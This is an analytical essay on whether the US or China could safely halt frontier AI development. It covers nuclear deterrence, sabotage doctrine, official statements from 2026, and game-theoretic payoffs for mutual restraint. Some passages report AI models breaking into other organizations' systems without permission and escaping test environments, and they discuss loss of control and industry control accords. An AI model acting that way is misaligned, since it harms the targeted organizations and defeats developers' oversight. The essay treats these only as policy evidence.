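Nuclear weapons are the greatest obstacle to domination. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed them in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Even a much stronger rival can't safely threaten the survival of a country that has this capability. The American economy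 is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on the issues most important to Russia.

An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the systems that order their use, or shoot down the surviving missiles. AI could help with each:

- **Finding the weapons.** AI could combine data from sonar, satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and could search satellite images for missile trucks. But radar barely penetrates seawater, and a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous. Defenders can also use decoys or hang netting over roads.
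- **Disabling command systems.** Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken these systems, although how vulnerable they are is very uncertain. But some command bunkers are 700 meters underground, and British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government.
- **Stopping the missiles.** AI could help to distinguish warheads from decoys and predict their paths. But an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and Russia could still overwhelm it.

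The attacker would have to do nearly all of this at the same time, and it couldn't rehearse against the real targets. Even a president whose AI had apparently located every Chinese weapon might not trust it enough to start a nuclear war.

Falling behind in AI could make a country less safe even if its nuclear deterrent survived. A rival that could destroy most of the country's weapons would limit its own losses in a war, which might make its threats more credible. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20, though many academics think that destroying 90% of a rival's weapons would achieve little, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. Winter-Levy also warns that countries may protect their weapons in dangerous ways, for example by letting lower-ranking officers order a launch.

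#### The cost of defeating it

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks AI could overcome these obstacles by making weapons cheaper. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. Today, an extra missile might cost $1 million and the interceptor to stop it $10 million, so the defender has to spend more than the attacker. If the interceptor cost $100,000, the defender would spend less. The state leading in AI could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with enough radar and laser satellites to search the oceans for submarines.

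Pimpale's figures do not establish this conclusion. A tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's price only to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving. Even a tenfold saving looks ambitious, judging by the accounts of the two rocket companies Pimpale examines. They spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, 21% or 22% on administration and sales, and the rest on production. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by roughly half to two thirds. For a tenfold saving, production costs would also have to fall by two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale notes, however, that production includes much office work too, and that military projects have more paperwork to automate.

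A rival would also see thousands of new satellites and have time to respond, although a leader with much lower costs might outbuild it. The rival would find it harder to notice better analysis of data that the leader already collects. Winter-Levy therefore compares how fast AI progress turns into an advantage with how fast other states adapt. For a lead to defeat deterrence, the leader would have to move faster than its rival could add decoys, build more launchers or repair its networks. A state that is a few months ahead is unlikely to manage this if AI improves gradually. Lalwani says the calculation could really change if AI went from below human ability to far above it within months.

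### Why winning might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions behind the race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, even for the likely winner.

A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before its rival's project is finished. It might strike data centers and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope the war stays limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were behind regularly entered direct military conflict with the leader. Better security at the leader's project gives a lagging state more reason to attack, because it can no longer keep up by stealing the leader's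 models.

The leader might avoid an attack if its rival didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then the rival would not be racing to build it. The leader might keep its project secret, but the enormous data centers would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it thought it could still win the race, but a race that close would leave no time for caution.

The race also makes loss of control more likely. A lead would be decisive only if AI progress were extremely fast, because otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene. Fast progress leaves little time to develop ways of controlling each new system, and an AI strong enough to defeat the world's armies would be just as dangerous to its developer if it escaped control. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country and make a coup easier, so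 the United States could win the race and still cease to be a democracy.

#### Replies to the trap

A rival might not attack to stop a state's AI project. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union but did not use them to stop the Soviet program. Winter-Levy explains that American leaders did not want to look like the aggressor and thought the public would not tolerate a first strike. The precedent is imperfect because a Soviet bomb did not threaten to disarm the United States. But extremely fast AI progress would also leave the rival little warning, so it might have to risk war based on a forecast.

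The argument is also weaker against people who fear a lasting disadvantage, as Prasad and Welch do, than against people who hope for domination. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish racing to superintelligence from preserving a general technological advantage, and they think the United States can preserve that advantage without racing to superintelligence.

More importantly for a halt, their argument supports mutual restraint much better than stopping alone. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it expects 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from racing. Restraint is better once q exceeds one ninth, or about 11%, so it requires little trust in the rival. But if the rival is certain to race, racing is still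 better.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing has a similar limit. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not be decisive, and the value of both racing from 2 to 1, because of the added risks. Mutual restraint is worth 3 and lone restraint 0. With these values, racing is never worse than restraint, whatever the rival does, so the case for restraint depends on its effect on the rival. Restraint has the higher expected value only if it cuts the rival's probability of racing by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. The values are only meant to rank the outcomes, and they leave out further benefits of cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint does make a rival less likely to race, but they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

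### Sabotage by the state that is behind

A state that has fallen behind might be able to stop the leading state without going to war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominating through AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the resulting system of deterrence, "mutually assured AI malfunction" or MAIM. States would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort. Because each state would expect the others to do this, none would try to build superintelligence. If the claim is right, falling behind is less dangerous than it seems, because a state that halts its own project can still stop a rival's.

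Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could do more than delay a rival. Attacks on large data centers would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms, which would eventually allow training in smaller or more scattered facilities. They note that even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have severely damaged their intended targets. A leading project might also use its own AI to repair flaws faster than attackers could find them. Missiles would then be the only threat, and a government that wrongly suspected a hidden training run might start a nuclear war.

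A delay could still be worthwhile if it gave both countries time to make AI safer or reach an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they leave open which course is more dangerous. A country that halts is likely to become less able to threaten its rival with sabotage over time, because the rival's defenses would improve while the halting country's AI did not.

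### Whether dropping safeguards makes a country safer

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri rejects three assumptions on which the policy of removing safeguards to stay ahead depends: that the lead will last, that safeguards really slow developers down, and that being first brings more security than the missing safeguards take away. On the second, Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up approval. After reforms that began in 1992, the American drug regulator's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. China's rules slow its companies too. Its regulators held back a chatbot from Baidu for about six months. However, these examples concern the design of rules and give no such reassurance about a halt, which stops development on purpose.

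Abiri judges the effect on security over three periods, following Amodei's 2023 testimony to the US Senate. Over about a year, the main dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly lowered share prices. Abiri argues that governments must require companies to label artificial images, explain how their platforms recommend content, and pay for harm they could have foreseen. Such rules might help people recognize foreign propaganda, but they would not stop a Russian intelligence unit from making it with its own model.

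For the next one to three years, Abiri worries most about AI that helps people with little training make biological weapons. Governments can respond by requiring tests before a model is released and by screening orders for DNA. This risk is a stronger argument for safeguards than for staying ahead, because a dangerous American model could harm Americans whichever country was ahead. If the model is available for anyone to download, its developer can't recall it.

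Beyond three years, the danger is AGI that nobody can control or recall. Abiri disputes the view that democracies must build it first to give it good values, because less scrupulous states could steal or modify whatever the democracies built. Abiri cites a leak of Meta's Llama 3 model as one example, but the supporting news report is about the original Llama in 2023. Abiri's example of a pause is better documented. Biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules, and then resumed. They were not competing for military dominance, so their success is better evidence that a field can recover from a pause than that rival states would agree to one.

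Abiri makes a good case that careless racing creates dangers at home. But a country might also be in danger if its rival pulled far ahead, and whether stopping is worthwhile depends on both risks.

### What each view implies for a halt

The worked game between two states can show how much these disagreements matter. In that game, a safe win is worth 1 and C measures how bad a catastrophe would be. The table varies only the value of losing safely. As before, the values are invented.

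| What second place means | Value of a safe loss | Stopping alone is better when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Domination by the rival | −1 | 18 |
| A lasting disadvantage | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| A temporary disadvantage, with nuclear deterrence intact | 0.5 | 3.75 |
| A setback comparable to losing ground in another industry | 0.8 | 0.9 |

People who expect a decisive strategic advantage belong in the first row. Katzke and Futerman accept that row for the sake of argument but think winning is worth much less than it seems. If a win is worth 0.6 instead of 1, the threshold falls only from 18 to 14.6, so a government that stopped alone would still be taking a grave risk. Pimpale also fears domination, but only after a rival has used its lead to build satellites and interceptors, which would probably take years. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, a government is not in the first row as long as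 it can still sabotage its rival.

Prasad and Welch are closest to the second row, although their concern about Taiwan begins only when China draws level. They should object much less to a halt that leaves the United States slightly ahead than to one a few months longer that lets China catch up. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's account of nuclear weapons supports the third row unless AI progress becomes extremely fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt that a small gap would be decisive is also a reason to expect a limited loss. Arbel and Tokson belong in the last row because they consider a lead in AI worth having but not fundamentally different from a lead in any other competitive industry. Abiri's view is similar, at least while rivals can copy one another within months.

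A government may also have to reassess the danger of falling behind as AI improves. If AI began to double its research output every month, a rival's six-month lead would be far more dangerous than it is when doubling takes a year. A halt that ended before that point would put much less at risk than one that began after it.

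## How officials in Washington and Beijing have weighed the choice

Although analysts disagree about how dangerous second place would be, most officials have publicly argued against slowing down. American officials think a slowdown would help China, while Chinese state media portray it as a way to keep China behind. Both governments have opposed a slowdown less consistently in their actions than in their public statements.

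### What American officials have said

On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that restricting AI now would favor established companies and hold back one of the most promising technologies in generations. He focused mainly on the drawbacks of caution and did not compare the danger of losing control of AI with the danger of falling behind.

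On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on leading developers to slow down, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk soon endorsed it. Trump dismissed the idea the next day. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), he accused "very negative forces" of exaggerating the danger and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins".

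Trump was less consistent about rules. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that on the same day he also spoke of putting guardrails in place. On September 14 he wrote on his social network that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

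On September 13, House Speaker Johnson acknowledged that AI needed safety measures to keep it from running out of control, but said Congress would not take the lead in regulating it. Chen reported that he called the loss of America's edge over China a "national security threat". Two days later, Johnson ruled out a moratorium and said AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI developers to be accountable for what they create but also thought it important to stay ahead of China.

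The three men reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Trump doubted that the danger was real, so he saw little reason to give up the lead. Johnson accepted the danger but considered the lead more important. Bessent hoped to hold companies responsible without giving up any of the lead, which is possible with some safety measures but not with a halt. They may also differ on what coming second would mean. Taken literally, "whoever wins AI wins" means that the rival would dominate, whereas Johnson's talk of an "edge" suggests a lasting disadvantage. Stopping alone would be easier to justify if the risk were a disadvantage rather than domination.

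They were also responding to a stronger proposal than Amodei's. He had asked for slower development, and only as far as American companies could slow down without losing their lead over China. Johnson rejected a moratorium, an objection that would apply to the Sanders and Casar bill but that Amodei had tried to avoid in his own proposal.

Trump's position softened somewhat in the fall. In September he wanted to stay ahead, but in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Taken literally, that condition would allow a good deal of restraint. If the United States had the average lead of seven months and its rival kept up America's earlier pace, an eight-month halt would leave it only one month behind. But Trump was speaking about guardrails in general, and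 on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

### What Washington has done

The US government took its strongest action against a leading developer three months before this debate, on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. An executive order that month had asked developers to give the government voluntary access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any intention to require licenses. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) and concludes that the government ended up with a licensing system in practice.

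Officials used export controls to take Anthropic's finished models away from users because they were concerned about what the models could do. They later restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for the same reason. Neither that concern nor export controls, which exist to keep technology away from foreigners, had much to do with misalignment. The order left Anthropic free to train the models' successors.

The case shows that Washington is willing to act against one of its best developers at short notice, using powers it already has. It is much weaker evidence of willingness to halt training, because withdrawing a model barely reduces the country's lead over China. Foreign developers also lose access to the model, including any that were distilling it. In June, concerns about dangerous capabilities and about China both favored withdrawal. In a decision about halting training, those concerns conflict, and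 no American administration has yet had to make that choice.

In September the government faced a problem closer to loss of control. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported models that reached beyond their test environments. On September 29 Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that developers agreed to set up:

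1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and developers should also make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
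4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Unlike the June order, the accord covers training, but none of its four layers requires a company to stop training at a given level of danger or gives the government power to make it stop. If an outside auditor found that a developer could no longer reliably control its newest model, the auditor would report to a committee of the developer's own board, and the board would decide what to do. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

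Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A team like the one in the second layer can therefore find a problem that management doesn't act on. The third and fourth layers might help if outside auditors and directors are more willing than executives to slow a company down.

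The accord does not require anyone to slow down, so it avoids the question of competition with China. Together with the June order, it suggests that the administration will accept safety measures as long as they do not reduce the U.S. lead.

### What Chinese ministries have said

On September 9, three days before Amodei's essay appeared, China's commerce ministry addressed a different subject, an accusation by American security agencies that Chinese companies had distilled American models on an industrial scale. The ministry called the charge groundless and distillation a common practice, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies but also offered professional discussions on AI risks, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

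Asked about Amodei's essay on September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, as quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The essay had proposed both a slowdown and tighter restrictions on China. Guo did not address the two separately or say whether China would consider slowing down without the restrictions.

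Later accounts made the ministry's answer sound more definite. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, wrote that the ministry had dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American supremacy. In the quoted remarks, Guo spoke of fearmongering but not of American supremacy, which was a theme of the state newspapers.

Chinese officials have spoken about losing control of AI. In March 2026 a defense ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that all AI weapon systems must remain under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). Jiang was answering a question about American demands for unrestricted military use of AI, so his remark was partly a criticism of Washington. Premier Li Qiang had less reason to criticize Washington when he told business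 leaders at the "Summer Davos" conference that they could not ignore "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology". The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control* reported that Li warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep up. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has also called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

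These officials may not all mean the same thing by losing control. Jiang was speaking of weapons that act without human orders, and Li mentioned loss of control together with "ethical lapses". Neither described an AI that resists correction. The remedy they usually propose is governance, meaning rules that develop alongside the technology. Xi Jinping called for a "just and equitable" system of global governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). A government can sincerely worry about controlling AI and still prefer regulation to a halt, as Johnson's remarks show in the American case.

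### State media and the charge of containment

Chinese state newspapers were much blunter than the ministries. In an editorial on September 13, the Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said the essay's true aim was to curb China's AI and exclude China from global governance. It added that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide, the same danger Amodei wanted to reduce.

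Over the following days it published interviews with experts who took a similar view. The telecom analyst Xiang Ligang saw a contradiction in the essay because Amodei acknowledged that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but also wanted restrictions on chips and models that would slow China and widen America's lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, thought that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese models. Both views appear in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

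Xiang has a point. Amodei did write that the proposed measures would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, and China gains nothing by joining a slowdown designed to keep it behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an analyst outside China, raised the same difficulty, asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute. Someone who supports both cooperation and restrictions could answer that the restrictions give China a reason to bargain, but that is true only if China can get them lifted by cooperating.

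The claims about motives are weaker. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argued that the American companies could hardly be sincere in calling for a slowdown while they were accelerating in compute, new models and preparations to sell shares. The telecom expert Ma Jihua told Qi that no company would slow down, but by the end of November Anthropic had delayed its next model, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed internal development "at a real competitive cost". Commercial motives and real concern can coexist. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, thought that AI companies gain from portraying their products as dangerous, but still warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

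State media are useful evidence of what the Chinese government wants readers to believe. The Global Times publishes in English for foreign readers, and the experts it quotes seldom disagree with one another. Its articles don't show how much weight Chinese leaders give to the risk of losing control of AI, or what they would accept in a negotiation.

### Development first

Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, gave a reason for continuing that did not depend on American motives. He argued that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive the risks that American developers report, and should build faster, according to *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported that Xu expected Chinese developers to reach the same judgment as the Americans once their models were equally advanced.

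If Xu is right, joint restraint would be hard to achieve. American officials refuse to slow down because China might catch up, but Chinese companies would take the risks seriously only after they had caught up. China would then become willing to hold back at about the time the United States lost the lead it was trying to protect. Xu's argument may be too pessimistic, since Chinese researchers can read about the American incidents and the models involved, and Premier Li evidently saw a danger without a Chinese accident. Huawei also makes AI chips and would sell fewer of them if Chinese developers slowed down.

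Academics and government advisers made a more detailed case at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong on December 2, 2026. The South China Morning Post reported their remarks the next day, and its report is summarized by Faisal and in Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another".

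However, Gao made an exception for systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which he would restrict. People who fear losing control of AI worry most about similar systems, so Gao and Amodei disagree less about which AI is dangerous than about whether developers need to slow down all other AI work to avoid building it.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, said the main difficulty with Gao's approach is that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set for it. If they can't tell, a restriction on only the dangerous systems takes effect too late, whereas a general slowdown doesn't require such a forecast. The panel also agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. That makes it harder to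 predict when a model will cross a limit.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace of AI development. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of accidents. Aviation also offers a precedent for stopping. In March 2019, after two crashes, China's aviation regulator was the first in the world to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, and airlines could not fly it again until regulators had approved the repairs. By that standard, a serious enough AI accident would justify withdrawing a model and perhaps suspending work on similar ones. But regulators could ground the 737 MAX because they knew which aircraft had crashed and could still recall the rest, which might not be possible with an AI system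 that people had lost control of.

None of these speakers decides Chinese policy, though Gao's committee role brings him closest to doing so. His exception for systems that change their own goals is the most specific sign of what China might restrict.

### What China is trying to build

The first premise of the argument against a halt is that the rival would keep developing frontier AI. American officials often assume that China is racing toward the same goal as the leading American companies, but much of the evidence suggests that the Chinese government cares more about getting existing AI into wide use.

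The clearest sign of China's priorities is the "AI Plus" plan, which its cabinet, the State Council, adopted in August 2025. The plan sets targets for how widely the country should use AI devices and agents, above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but no date for building AI with general human ability. *China's AI strategy hailed* (Yang, 2026) reports that speakers at a Hong Kong forum in March 2026 praised the government for promoting AI among companies and public bodies. However, the report comes from a state newspaper, and Jeffrey Ding's work on slow Chinese adoption suggests that a government may push hard for wide use because the country is behind in it.

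Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Alibaba, for example, has a roadmap toward superintelligence. Chow reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (June 2026) that Chinese developers were pursuing self-improving AI as they tried to close the gap with Anthropic. The government has not stopped them. It may see no conflict between these ambitions and putting AI to practical use, since better models are also more useful in factories and offices.

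Chinese developers would probably carry on if the United States stopped alone, whether or not their government had decided to race for superintelligence. But a government that mainly wants AI to be widely used could keep most of what it wants during a pause in training, because its companies and public offices could still adopt existing models. It would therefore give up less by agreeing to a joint halt than a government counting on reaching superintelligence first, and it might also put less of its scarce compute into catching up with a rival that had halted.

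China's aims could change quickly, though. Its leaders might give frontier AI a much higher priority if they came to see it as decisive for military power, and an American halt could persuade them that they had a chance to take the lead.

### Why the two risks get unequal weight

Officials in both countries pay more attention to the rival than to the risk of losing control of their own AI, partly because a rival's progress is easier to track. Newspapers report the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage and cover new Chinese models the day they come out, and customs records show where chips go. Nobody has a similar measure of how close a project is to losing control. Developers can count incidents, but a model that hacks its way out of a test may be a warning of disaster or a fault that engineers can fix within weeks.

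Such doubt changes the decision even for an official who thinks a catastrophe would be terrible. If, in the worked game, the warnings about AI have only some chance of being right and AI is perfectly safe otherwise, the required value of C rises steeply.

| Chance that the warnings are right | Halts if the rival halts, when C is above | Halts even if the rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
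| 100% | 3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 7 | 14.6 |
| 25% | 15 | 30.6 |
| 10% | 39 | 78.6 |

For an official who gives the warnings a 10% chance of being right, a catastrophe has to seem about 12 times worse to justify stopping alone than it does for an official who is sure of them. That position is coherent, but officials rarely apply the same doubt to the danger of coming second. Analysts disagree about whether second place would mean domination or an ordinary setback, and nobody has measured that either. Suppose an official gives the warnings an even chance of being right, and also sees an even chance that a safe loss would be worth 0.8 instead of 0.2. The average value of a safe loss is then 0.5, and the threshold for stopping alone falls from 14.6 to 8.75.

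Governments also have more people working on the rival than on preventing loss of control. In early September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly made the accusation about distillation, ABC News reported. Three weeks later, the White House entrusted control of those same models to the companies, their auditors and their boards. The United States has a government institute that tests AI models, but no agency with comparable power whose main task is to prevent loss of control. Existing institutions also influence which remedies officials choose. When the models worried officials in June, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, a tool for keeping technology from foreigners.

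Under Grieco's formula, a shared risk is less pressing for officials who think in terms of relative position. Losing the lead gives a government an opponent to blame and a reason to act first. Officials may also expect to be blamed if the United States halts and China overtakes it, because voters can see that result, whereas nobody can prove that a halt prevented a catastrophe.

Visible accidents had some effect on officials in 2026. After a summer of incidents, Johnson spoke of AI running out of control, and the companies promised the president to keep their models from hacking. But the response was milder than in June, when officials made a company withdraw its products because of their capabilities. The incidents were public and the companies had confirmed them, so uncertainty alone does not explain the difference. Officials were unwilling to slow American developers, which a stronger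 response would have required.

Beijing has less trouble than Washington in telling companies what to do. It already regulates recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and in May 2026 it confirmed that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law, Kanchwala noted. But it has more reason to distrust a proposal to slow down, since the proposal would come from the United States, which controls the best chips and is ahead in AI.

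### Exercises and private reasoning

Exercises in which players act as officials offer some evidence of how governments might decide under pressure. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players act as senior members of the US National Security Council during a wave of damaging AI cyberattacks. They don't know at first whether a hostile state, a terrorist group or an AI acting on its own is responsible, and their response depends heavily on the answer. This is what one would expect if officials reason mainly about opponents, since a hostile state calls for deterrence or retaliation, while a rival government could help against an AI that has escaped control.

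The exercise also suggests that officials could mistake an AI that has escaped control for a foreign attack, especially if they have spent years preparing for one. They could then respond to an accident by speeding up their own project or by threatening the country whose help they need.

The war game that Katzke and Futerman cite had more worrying results, because states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in military conflict with the leader. Together, the two exercises give some support to the view that officials focus on rivals, but they provide little evidence about a halt ordered in advance. RAND's players respond to an attack that has already happened, whereas a government considering a halt has only warning signs and would immediately give something up by stopping. Players also know that the scenario's designers consider the danger worth rehearsing, which real officials may doubt.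 Unlike officials, players do not risk losing an election or a career if they choose to stop.

Public statements may be a poor guide to what leaders think in private. In the week that Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, The Straits Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two governments were planning to discuss frontier AI safety risks. Trump made those statements less than two months before the midterm elections, and officials who rejected a moratorium were also speaking to investors and voters. The administration has kept much of its reasoning secret. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration would not release details of how it tests new models. The government may know of dangers that it does not discuss, or its tests may have reassured officials.

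Public statements from Beijing also need to be read with caution. Chinese academics who advise the government have reason to stay close to its official position, and a ministry spokesman's answer to a question about an American company is not a decision by the leadership. Premier Li's warning and the state security chief's call for a system to manage AI risks suggest that top officials are concerned, but neither shows how leaders would weigh that concern against the chance to overtake the United States.

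Both governments also have a reason to sound less willing to stop than they are. If Washington announced that it would halt on its own once the danger became great enough, Beijing could wait for that to happen instead of offering anything in return. If Beijing promised to slow down, it would give up one of the few things it could trade for better access to chips. A public refusal to stop may therefore be sincere, or it may be an opening position in a negotiation.

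## What could make a rival's promise to stop believable

If some public refusals to stop are bargaining positions, the United States and China might one day promise each other to halt. Each would then have to decide how much to trust the other's promise. The worked game between two states shows how much confidence in a rival's promise a government needs before halting becomes its better choice.

### How sure a state has to be

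The rival's choice matters only when C, the cost of a catastrophe, lies between 3 and 6.6, where the game is a trust game. With the payoffs of that game, halting alongside a rival that halts improves the state's result by 0.1C − 0.3, and halting while the rival races worsens it by 0.33 − 0.05C. If q is the probability that the rival will hold back, halting is better once

q > (0.33 − 0.05C) / (0.03 + 0.05C).

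At C = 3.5, a state that halts gains 0.05 if its rival keeps its promise to stop and loses 0.155 if the rival breaks it. The loss is about three times the gain, so the state needs odds of about three to one that the rival will keep its promise.

| Cost of a catastrophe, C | Confidence in the rival needed before halting |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 76% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 6 | 9% |

The more a government fears catastrophe, therefore, the less confidence it needs in its rival before it halts. A government at C = 3.5 needs to be fairly sure of its rival, while one at C = 5 should halt even if it thinks the rival will probably cheat. Evidence that AI is dangerous could help an agreement as much as better inspections, but only if it convinces both governments. If Washington became more afraid but believed that Beijing still put C below 3, it would expect Beijing to race despite any agreement it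 had signed.

A state also needs less confidence in a rival's promise if betrayal would do it less harm. If losing safely is worth 0.5 instead of 0.2, a government at C = 3.5 needs 6% confidence instead of 76%.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A government that meant to cheat would make the same promise as an honest one, so the promise alone proves little. A costly signal is an act that a cheating government would be less willing to perform. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) sorts these signals into four kinds, according to when the state bears the burden and whether that burden depends on what the state does later.

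The paper is about a promise by the United States not to use AI to threaten another country's survival, rather than a promise to halt. The United States would keep developing AI, perhaps as far as a decisive strategic advantage, and the promise is meant to make a rival less likely to start a war to prevent that advantage. The four kinds of signal can also support a promise to halt, and the examples below apply them that way.

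| Signal | When the state pays | Example for a promise to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | The president announces a halt and Congress writes it into law, so resuming would mean a public fight |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | The government makes its leading developer delete a half-trained model |
| Installment costs | Over time, whatever it does later | The government commits itself to paying for a large inspection agency for ten years |
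| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers them if it keeps the promise | The government puts chips in a third country, which may seize them if training resumes |

Reducible costs are the least familiar of these. In the usual example, a state backs up a threat to fight by building bomb shelters. It pays for them immediately and recovers part of the expense only if war comes, because fewer of its people die. Patell and Guest reverse the idea, so that a state recovers its costs by holding back.

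They think sunk and installment costs would do little to make the promise they study believable. A state that plans to dominate its rivals has even more to gain from being trusted than a harmless one, so it would accept any such cost that the harmless state would accept.

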